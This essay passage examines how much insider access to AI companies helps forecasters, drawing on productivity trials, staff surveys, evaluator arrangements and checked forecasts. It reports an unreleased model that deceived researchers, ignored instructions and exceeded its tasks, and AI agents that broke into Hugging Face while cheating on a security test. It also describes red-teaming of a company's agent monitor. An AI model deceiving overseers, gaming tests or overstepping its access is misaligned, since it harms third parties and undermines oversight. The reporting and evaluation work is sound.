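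These intervals don't measure quite the same thing. A model needs more training and testing after pretraining, so nobody at OpenAI had the finished GPT-4 for the full seven months. For Mythos, outsiders received scores but no model. The gap has probably shrunk by less than the figures suggest. Buck thinks competition is the main reason it has shrunk at all, because holding back a leading model for seven months is now too risky for OpenAI.

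The most recent case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI planned to release in October 2026 as the successor to GPT-6 Astra, launched in early September. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), published on 29 September, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped the plan. People had expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help, but in internal tests it ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

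In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). If this model is at least as capable as the shelved GPT-6.1, the public was about two months behind the people who tested GPT-6.1 in September. InfoCity also reports that OpenAI's staff use GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model released at the same time, as their standard model. That suggests the gap between staff and the public is small in everyday work, although some researchers surely have access to something better.

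A visitor to OpenAI in mid-September might have seen GPT-6.1 Astra working and heard that it would be released in October. Despite this excellent access, the visitor's forecast would have been wrong about an event only weeks away. Someone who waited until the end of September and relied on newspaper reports would have made a more accurate forecast.

### What anyone can learn without a visit

When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card, which describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards. In its card for an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported that neither new model reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. GPT-6.2 Astra later became the company's first public model to reach that threshold. An outsider could have followed this important change over about three months just by reading what OpenAI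 published.

But system cards leave a lot out. OpenAI measures a model's capabilities at maximum reasoning effort and its safety at the lowest setting, which accounts for most use, so the two sets of results describe the model under different conditions. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave the company zero for disclosing how it acquires training data. For two of its 2025 models, OpenAI had said little more than that its training data came from the public internet, partners, users and its own trainers.

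Benchmark results are easy to find but become less useful as models approach perfect scores. OpenAI's launch page for *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores of 98% on a test of very hard mathematics, 99.9% on a test of unfamiliar puzzles and 100% on a test of hacking skill. A later model can hardly improve on these scores, so the same tests will not show how much better it is.

Outsiders can learn more from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learned in training. Anyone can then run the model, examine it and train it further. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. The gap on its capabilities index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

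How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found a lag of about seven months on Epoch AI's own test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Developers can prepare a model for public questions, deliberately or not, so the longer estimates are probably a better guide to how open models would do on unfamiliar work. A forecaster who used only open-weight models would see roughly what closed models could do four to ten months earlier.

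Sources also disagree about the trend in the gap between open and closed models. The research firm SemiAnalysis found in August 2026 that open models take half as long to catch up with each generation. But Stanford HAI (2026) found that the performance gap reopened in 2025 after briefly closing the year before. Both can be right because SemiAnalysis timed how long open models took to match the first closed model of each era, and by then closed models had improved further.

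Buck argues that outsiders can learn about many safety-relevant aspects of training from open-weight models, though developers still keep some things secret, such as the data mixture. For questions about how models work, downloading one may therefore be more useful than touring the company that made it. But developers probably trained many open models partly on the output of closed ones. If so, open-model developers are further behind in their methods than in their models' scores.

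DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, shows why a forecaster shouldn't rely on American informants alone. Buck recalls that its V3 model was much better than most people expected, including employees of American AI companies. In March 2026 Anthropic had a clear but not large lead over DeepSeek on a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. Anthropic was first with a rating of 1,503, and DeepSeek had 1,424. Under the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer Anthropic's model about 61% of the time.

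### What stops a visitor

Outsiders who test unreleased models usually have to sign confidentiality agreements. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with testers. These treat unreleased models and all their output as confidential, including work that a tester created with them. Testers must get written approval before publishing their work, and OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Under one excerpt, the duty of secrecy ends after two years, except for trade secrets.

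These terms are reasonable for a company with valuable secrets, but they restrict the information a forecaster wants. A model's outputs stop being confidential under this definition once OpenAI releases it, but by then everyone else can test it too. If OpenAI never releases the model, as with GPT-6.1 Astra, the tester might have to keep its outputs confidential until the two years end.

Employees also have reason to be careful. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, which reprints a CNBC report. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. Staff who believe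 his account will tell a visitor less, whether or not he is right about the dismissals.

Companies also choose what to demonstrate. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it described a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and Astra did so 0% of the time. These figures may well be accurate, but anyone who extrapolated from them would have expected the next model to stay within bounds too. Later that month, OpenAI was reported to have shelved that next model for going out of bounds.

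Late disclosure is harder for a visitor to allow for, because he can't ask about an event he has never heard of. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a security test. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a series of admissions that followed, including one about the hacking of an Australian government website. Before the first disclosure, a visitor would probably have heard about none of this, and his hosts may not have known about all of it. In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, though no court has yet tested that number.

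### Evaluators inside the companies

A few outsiders do get access to internal information at AI companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has used a procedure much like JTEC's. When it reviewed an Anthropic report in 2025 on the risk of sabotage by AI models, METR drew on internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. It tried to mark the conclusions that depended on evidence the public could not see, a practice that could be useful for any forecaster with privileged access.

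METR's staff have also tested systems themselves. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, done with Redwood Research. Interviews with the companies' staff would not have revealed the weaknesses if the companies didn't already know about them.

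Until recently, though, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, also warns that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, before releasing it. Testing the final version also gives a forecaster little advantage, since the public will soon see the same model.

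In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team this access. Six people received company laptops, office space and internal tools. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

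The terms of outside access vary a good deal, as shown by the contracts OpenAI published in 2025, Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

| Outsider | May see | May publish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tester at OpenAI, 2025 terms | Early versions of models, sometimes with fewer safeguards or with their reasoning visible | Work that OpenAI has approved |
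| SecureBio at Anthropic | What it needs for narrow reviews | Findings that Anthropic has approved |
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's risk staff see, except customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture | Its own assessments, without approval but with redactions in a few fixed categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Code, data, training results and unfinished models that bear on agreed claims | Independent conclusions, though OpenAI can limit the evidence it prints for them |

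METR can also say publicly whether it thinks Anthropic's redactions were justified. Apollo has a similar right to explain the limits of its work, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay to review OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

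Critics think OpenAI has fallen short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors cannot read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees at all (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo can speak freely only with staff OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

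Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme and its choice of partners but agreed that it did not amount to employee-level access. He quotes a rule that Apollo cannot publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI from careless remarks and should keep some errors out of the reports. But it would be especially awkward for expert scanning, and Toffler and Kaku would have had to leave out much of the material in their books.

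Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work, although the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this with an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company. Because of Accenture's financial ties to Anthropic, a forecaster should probably give more weight to METR's reports than to Accenture's, at least until both have a track record.

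Published reviews also take time. METR's reviews of parts of Anthropic's February and August 2026 risk reports appeared roughly two to three months after the reports. That is quick for careful work, but readers get the outside check at about the time an insider's advantage runs out.

### How many months access is worth

Buck estimates that advantage at 2.5 months. He asked himself how far into the future a crystal ball would have to see before he valued it as much as the private information he would get from a job at a frontier AI company. He counted only information that would help him make AI go well. AI company staff he had asked gave a similar median, but he is unsure and would like someone to run a proper survey.

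The figure needs adjusting for a visiting forecaster. Buck talks to AI company researchers constantly and hears many rumours, so someone without his contacts would gain more from getting inside. But his figure is for working at a company. He thinks a technical employee closes more than half of the information gap between an outside researcher like himself and the chief executive. A two-day visitor would close much less of it.

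The value also depends on the question. The estimates below are rough judgments from the cases in which the timing is known.

| Question | What an employee's access might add |
|---|---|
| What will the company's next model be able to do? | One to three months |
| Which new training methods work? | Usually little, occasionally most of a year |
| How does the company train for safety and respond to misbehaviour? | The most, since much of it may never become public |
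| What are competitors about to release? | Little beyond gossip |
| How will the public use the product? | Almost nothing |

Seeing research results can be valuable because companies rarely announce their disappointments. Buck believes OpenAI staff knew well before outsiders that scaling up one kind of training for AI agents would not, on its own, produce massive gains. He would also have liked to know early about the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which describe how best to divide computing power between a larger model and more data. People at Anthropic and OpenAI knew them before Google's DeepMind published them. A visitor could have used either finding to correct a trend-based forecast.

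Some employees Buck knows have moderately changed their minds about safety risks after seeing how their companies train models, while others say the private information made little difference. Access has been least useful for predicting how the public will react. Even the people who built ChatGPT seem to have been surprised by its success.

A simple model shows how often a single visit would pay off. Suppose a company makes one discovery a year, at a random time, that would change a forecaster's mind, and keeps each one secret for *d* months. The chance that it is hiding at least one on the day he arrives is

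1 − e^(−*d*/12).

If discoveries stay secret for 2.5 months, a visitor with complete access has about a 19% chance of learning of at least one of that importance. If they stay secret for ten months, as o1 did, the chance rises to 57%. If his hosts tell him about only half of their discoveries, the chances fall to about 10% and 34%.

An advantage of 2.5 months also matters much less for long forecasts. It covers about 40% of a six-month forecast, but only 4% of a five-year forecast and 2% of a ten-year one. In earlier computing, laboratory work could take decades to reach general use, but a visitor to an AI company now learns about a model only shortly before the public does. He would do better to ask which methods have failed and what the company would need for its next advance, since the answers may stay useful after the current model is out of date.

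Buck expects the advantage to shrink further in the near term, as competition makes companies release models faster. But it could grow quickly if one company pulled far ahead, for example because its AI systems were speeding up its own research. That company would have less reason to release its best models, and outsiders would be judging its progress from older ones. AI might also progress far more in two months than it does now.

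## AI practitioners' reports compared with measurement

A visitor to a frontier AI company will probably ask its engineers how much faster AI makes them. Their answers matter for forecasting because AI that speeds up AI research would make later models arrive sooner. But people can be badly wrong about what AI does for them, and in the best test so far they were wrong even about whether it saved them time. Engineers at these companies do have some advantages as informants. Like von Hippel's lead users, they work with the newest tools before most people do, and the question is about their own work rather than the future.

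### A trial of early-2025 tools

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) paid 16 developers $150 an hour to complete 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Before each task, the developer estimated how long it would take with and without AI. The researchers then simulated a coin toss to decide whether the developer could use AI. Afterwards the developer reported how long the task took, including any changes reviewers had asked for.

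The developers expected AI to cut task time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts, some of them from frontier AI companies, to predict the result, and offered them money for accuracy. The economists predicted a saving of 39% and the machine learning experts 38%, so both groups were further off than the developers.

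The tools dated from February to June 2025. Developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now far out of date. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five: the developers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew the code very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI's output was unreliable, and the AI lacked unwritten knowledge. Several of these would matter much less in a new project, and the researchers thought better models might well speed up the same developers.

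The developers' mistake is surprising because the slowdown was calculated from times they reported themselves for each task. They were also fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longer, with a correlation between forecast and actual time of 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. But they did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so nobody saw how long it would have taken the other way. An interviewer who asks engineers how much faster AI makes them is asking for this same missing comparison.

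The trial had a small sample of sixteen people, who chose which tasks to submit. A participant who wrote *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. He also left out large, open-ended projects, where he thought AI might have helped more. He thought the result might be valid for its time, but that citing it three months later would be a mistake. He was probably right about the slowdown, but later research has not superseded the finding that users misjudged AI's effect in the same way. As of May 2026, METR, which ran the trial, knew of no other study that had compared beliefs and measurements for the same people.

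### The second experiment

METR began another study in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones. Both confidence intervals extend to 9% more time, so neither result rules out a slowdown. METR believes AI was helping developers more than it had a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

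The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, though METR's cut in pay to $50 an hour may also have contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. Another completed none of the tasks on which he was not allowed to use AI.

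A study can miss much of AI's benefit when developers withhold tasks from it. If AI would have halved the time needed for a withheld fifth of their work and saved 4% on the rest, it would have saved about 13% overall. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimated speed-ups of 5% to 25% depending on the context. Its overall estimate was about 20%, based on assumptions that the author deliberately chose from the high end.

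Developers in the first trial overestimated how much AI helped their speed, while the measured effect in the second trial was probably too low. A forecaster therefore can't assume that the measurement is right whenever it conflicts with practitioners' reports. Developers' refusal to give up AI is evidence that they value it, but not necessarily for its speed. Some people in the first trial said that AI made the work take less effort.

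### What Anthropic's staff reported

In August 2025 Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. On average they said they used Claude in 59% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive. They put the figures for a year earlier at 28% and 20%. Fourteen percent said they had more than doubled their productivity, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work.

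When Anthropic asked how Claude affected the time people spent on each kind of task, the answers clustered at opposite ends, which the average doesn't show. Some people spent much more time, often because they had to debug Claude's code or work out what it did. Others used the time to test more thoroughly or to persist with problems they would once have abandoned. A visitor who interviewed two or three engineers could easily have met people from only one of these groups.

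Anthropic compared the 50% gain its staff reported with a measured figure. After its engineering organisation adopted the coding tool Claude Code, each engineer merged 67% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review) a day. The staff are therefore unlikely to have imagined the whole gain, but the figure doesn't show how valuable the extra work was. The staff estimated that they would not otherwise have done 27% of the work Claude helped with, or about 16% of all their work. If those extra tasks were worth nothing, which surely undervalues them, the gain would fall from 50% to about 26%.

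Anthropic also responded to METR's trial, suggesting that its own employees had learned to give Claude suitable tasks and that the trial did not account for this skill. The response is only partly convincing, because the developers in the trial were free not to use AI on any task where they expected it not to help. Anthropic's employees may have been better at making that choice, but a survey can't establish that they were.

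The way the questions were asked is another reason for caution. In Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, employees first gave their names, then recalled how much they had used AI twelve months earlier by choosing a band 20 percentage points wide. Few people can remember this accurately, and those who give their names may hesitate to tell an AI company that its product slows them down.

### How sixteen answers entered a safety decision

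Anthropic also surveys its staff to judge whether a model is dangerous. One danger is a model that can automate AI research, since progress might then outpace the company's safeguards. Its models had reached the top of most of its tests of autonomous work, so for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines that survey in detail.

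The crucial question was whether the model, with modest improvements to the tools around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. At first, five of the 16 participants did not choose the most reassuring answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model after thinking about it more. It then wrote that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR expected Anthropic to correct the statement.

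Asking people what they meant is sensible because they often misread questions. But Anthropic followed up only with the five whose answers implied more risk, so any changes of mind could only make the result more reassuring. It could also have questioned some of the other eleven. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the five, though it received only summaries of the conversations.

The most reassuring answer employees could give was "Unlikely", which covered every probability below 50%, so someone who saw a 45% chance would give the same answer as someone who saw a 1% chance. Only 15 people answered. Even if they had been a random sample of the staff, their agreement would be compatible with up to about 18% of all staff disagreeing. Employees could also see from the survey's title and opening line that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model required a higher safety level, and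 METR thought this might have nudged them towards saying no.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it based this on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without a credible report that the model had automated an important field of research, rather than on the survey. It would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's report. METR added that a model could dramatically speed up AI research while people still chose the direction, so ruling out full automation doesn't rule out the danger.

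For its next major model, Mythos, Anthropic polled 130 research staff in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that the model increased their output about fourfold. The larger sample is an improvement, but it would not correct a shared mistake like the one made by the developers METR studied.

### Counting what the companies do

Company records don't depend on practitioners' memory or opinions. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

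Not all of that rise was due to AI. He and colleagues estimated that AI had increased output by 46%, by comparing developers with their own earlier records and with colleagues in the same month. Two stricter methods gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant. The researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows with practice, but developers chose when to adopt AI, so the exact effect remains uncertain.

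Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. This fits METR's first trial, in which experts on large, old projects gained nothing. A visitor who watches engineers build something new may therefore be seeing the kind of work AI helps with most.

The gain also added reviewing work that pull request counts don't capture. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. AI reviewers took over much of the checking. Reversed changes did not become more common, which suggests that quality did not suddenly collapse, but He and colleagues say their checks do not show how valuable the added code was.

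Anthropic has tried to measure AI's role in research more directly with its R&D Automation Index, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes. The index uses a six-level scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. The share of Anthropic's AI research and development at that level rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, and none of the work was fully autonomous.

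Anthropic's own models produced these figures by rating Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work, and the lack of a standard method. Outside evaluators with access to the records could reduce that risk by rating a sample themselves. A task moves up a level when the human stops directing the AI closely, so a modest improvement in reliability could cause a large jump by moving many tasks at once. The index also measures only who does the work, so it doesn't show how much faster the company advances.

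Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, reached a more sceptical conclusion from OpenAI's data on real research tasks. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but calculates that this feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Naam's November 2026 follow-up, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looks at time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate. At 80% success, the horizon for OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's benchmark results had implied.

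Naam is right that real work is messier than a benchmark with automatic scoring, but the data cover only four months at one company. Staff may also give AI more difficult tasks as it improves. If those tasks are harder than others of the same length, the measured horizon will understate how fast AI is improving. Naam also notes that Anthropic had not released comparable data, so he could not check whether its experience was similar.

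METR has since examined Anthropic's internal figures on the pace of AI progress. Noahpinion, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, quotes METR's guess that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. This guess is consistent with Anthropic's own finding in September 2026 that there had been no sustained twofold acceleration. If progress had become 1.5 times as fast, for example, and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made it 1.4 times as fast. Noahpinion cautions that readers cannot check much of the evidence, because METR relied on non-public data.

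### Why reports and measurements differ

The figures look contradictory partly because people have measured different things. In the table, a value of 1 means no change.

| People and date | What they reported | What researchers or the company counted |
|---|---|---|
| METR's first trial, early 2025 | 1.25 times the speed | 0.84 times the speed |
| Anthropic staff, August 2025 | 1.5 times the productivity | 1.67 times the merged pull requests after adopting Claude Code |
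| Anthropic research staff, March 2026 | About 4 times the output | No matching measure |
| Company studied by He and colleagues, April 2026 | Not asked | 2.09 times the pull requests, of which AI explains about 1.46 times |

Much of the confusion comes from which tasks people choose to do. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported increase in the value of the work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. METR had expected a gap because some tasks take so little effort with AI that people start doing them even when they aren't very important.

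METR gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of the working week making a website with AI. If the site would have taken 30 times as long by hand, the academic works 3.9 times as fast over the whole week (0.9 + 30 × 0.1). But nobody would have spent three weeks on the site without AI. If it is worth as much to the academic as two tenths of a week of ordinary work, the value of the week has risen by only 10%, and the academic can honestly report either figure.

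People also tend to leave out some of the time a task takes. Suppose AI cuts a programming task from five hours to three but raises a colleague's review time from half an hour to an hour and a half. The programmer reports a saving of 40%, but the team has saved only 18%. People can also understate the saving. Someone who runs three AI agents at once, on tasks that would each have taken an hour by hand, may finish all three in an hour. Recording an hour for each task would then show no saving. METR had this difficulty in its second experiment.

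The amount of code engineers produce can rise much faster than the pace of research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, says that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. According to The Decoder, human code review has become the bottleneck there. Research also needs experiments, which take computing power and time.

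### Better questions for an interviewer

The trial suggests asking practitioners about things they have observed. Developers could report how long a task had taken, but not how long it would have taken without AI. An interviewer can choose a recently finished project and ask when it started, who worked on it, how much of the AI's output the team threw away and who checked the rest. The interviewer can then compare it with earlier projects of the same kind, using dates from the company's records. The engineer shouldn't choose the project, since people tend to remember the one where AI did something astonishing.

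The interviewer should also ask whether the team would have done the work without AI and, if so, what it would have given up to make room for it. The answers help separate valuable gains from extra work of little value. METR asked more directly how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would need to replace the respondent working with AI. People may find this number easier to picture than a percentage, but they still have to imagine working without AI. METR had expected two of its other questions about value to produce nearly equivalent answers, but they did not, so it helps to ask about value in more than one way.

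METR recommends putting such questions to managers or people who study productivity rather than to individual engineers. It thinks they are closer to experts on whether spending on AI tools pays off and might give less biased answers. But they can be biased too, particularly managers who have promised to double output. METR's employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group in its survey, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. An interviewer could describe the trial before asking for an estimate, though a more cautious answer isn't necessarily more accurate.

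Very large claims are worth checking against the work itself. Seven of METR's respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could find public results of the work for only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

Interviewing the same people again helps in checking their predictions. The median respondent in METR's survey estimated a twofold gain in value for March 2026 and expected a 2.5-fold gain by March 2027. If the same people report a 2.5-fold gain then, that will show only that their impressions changed as they expected. An interviewer could learn more by also asking each of them to name a project that their team will finish by that date only if the gain is real.

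## AI insiders' forecasts compared with those of outsiders

Several forecasts that people in AI companies made in 2025 can now be checked, as can some that outsiders made about AI. The insiders mostly expected progress sooner than it came, and the outsiders later. But there are few such forecasts, and the two groups rarely answered the same question.

Insiders differ in what they know and in what they gain from their public claims. Company leaders see the most, but they have to persuade investors and recruits. Technical staff know their own projects in detail and usually gain less from a bold public claim. Former staff can speak more freely, but their knowledge soon goes out of date. Academic researchers are insiders in the field but don't normally see the companies' unreleased models.

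The outsiders include trained generalists known as superforecasters. Most earned the name by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, 2026).

### What researchers say in interviews

In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) of Epoch AI asked eight researchers from companies, nonprofits and universities how much of their work AI would take over within five years. All eight expected the change to come mainly from automating coding and debugging, but they disagreed about how fast it would happen. Two predicted that AI agents would write code and run experiments from a plain-language description, which could automate half or more of their work. Two expected only modest help, and the other four fell in between. One researcher called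 a productivity gain of 20% to 50% an extremely optimistic upper bound.

Owen also showed them sample tasks from tests of AI research ability. In one, the AI had to replace a component of a language model with a variant that needs less compute, retrain the model and measure the result. One researcher said an AI able to do this would automate 60% of his or her time. Another thought it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project". Six of the eight expected AI that could pass such tests to automate a lot of research, but six also doubted AI would pass them soon. The concrete tasks let Owen separate disagreement about when AI would gain an ability from disagreement about how much the ability would matter.

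The five years do not end until August 2029, but the pessimists already look too cautious about coding. Anthropic's staff reported an average gain of 50% only a year after the interviews. Self-reports like these can be badly wrong, as METR's trial showed, but the supposed upper bound no longer looks extreme.

The largest of these interview studies is *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, by Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026). They invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The interviewers asked whether AI would automate AI research, what the obstacles might be, whether companies would release models that could do it, and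 what governments should do.

Field and colleagues used expert scanning but kept better records than Toffler or Kaku did. They published their questions, a list of participants by type of employer, and counts of who said what. They also kept participants anonymous, so no one needed to impress investors. But only 14% of those invited took part, and people who found the subject silly were probably less likely to accept. Ten of the 25 participants came through professional contacts or other participants' recommendations. One person developed the categories for the answers, and no second person checked them. Anthropic's Claude sorted participants into the groups shown in the charts.

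Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement. Academics more often saw major obstacles, especially in coming up with original ideas. One PhD student argued that language models could not produce ideas that change a field, partly because even experts can't recognise such ideas in advance.

Participants explained the disagreement in different ways. One former company researcher said that people inside had seen one objection to AI progress after another turn out to be false. A professor said that scepticism was part of academic culture, and another participant said academics feared losing funding if they discussed an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design ever better successors. Sceptics replied that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they need to please investors. Some company staff said that "deep believers" tend to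 leave universities for the companies.

If people who already expect fast progress are more likely to join AI companies, interviews at a single date can't show whether working there makes people expect faster progress. A researcher would have to question the same people before and after they joined. The four former employees held mixed views, but they are too few to settle the question.

One company researcher suggested dating the change by extending the trend in the time horizons that METR measures. If they kept doubling, "you can put it on a calendar", and AI might need five more doublings to handle 40-hour tasks. At seven months per doubling, that would take until the summer of 2028, and at four months, until the spring of 2027. But METR's chart is public, so an outsider could have extended the trend without visiting the company.

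### Would companies keep their best models?

Field and colleagues also asked participants to forecast whether companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. These forecasts can now be partly checked against events. Of the twenty participants who gave a clear view, ten expected companies to keep such models for themselves, four expected a public release, and six said it would depend on the company or the government.

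The most common reason participants gave for secrecy was that a released model would help competitors. They also thought computing power would be worth more in a company's own research than in serving customers. The most common reason for release was money. A startup founder said people overrated the chance of secrecy because the companies "need to raise another $20 billion every year".

So far, the founder, an outsider who thought about the companies' finances, has been closer to the truth on this question than many people who knew the technology well. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public even though it had reached the company's own "High" threshold for speeding up AI development. The other view had some basis, since Anthropic did withhold Mythos at first, and companies may still keep a more powerful model to themselves.

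### Ninety per cent of the code

The best-known insider forecast whose deadline has passed comes from the Council on Foreign Relations' March 2025 event, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code in three to six months. He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI was writing essentially all of it. The "may" means the second statement can't be wrong, but the first can be checked because it gives a number and a deadline.

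The forecast that AI would write 90% of code by September 2025 failed badly if it referred to all programmers. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports that Google's chief executive said in 2024 that AI wrote just over a quarter of the company's new code. Few companies had better access to AI, so the industry as a whole was never likely to reach 90% in time.

Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* tested a more charitable reading of Amodei's forecast, that it applied only to his own company. Based on public statements and private conversations with employees, it estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared software in October 2025, though a minority of teams had reached 90%. Including scripts that people run once and throw away would bring the company-wide figure nearer 90%, but most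 people wouldn't count those.

Amodei did not concede that his prediction had been wrong. In September he put the share at "70, 80, 90%", and in October he called the prediction "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that this applied to many teams but not uniformly. Redwood Research concluded that his offhand statements deserve little trust, even on a fairly simple question about his own company.

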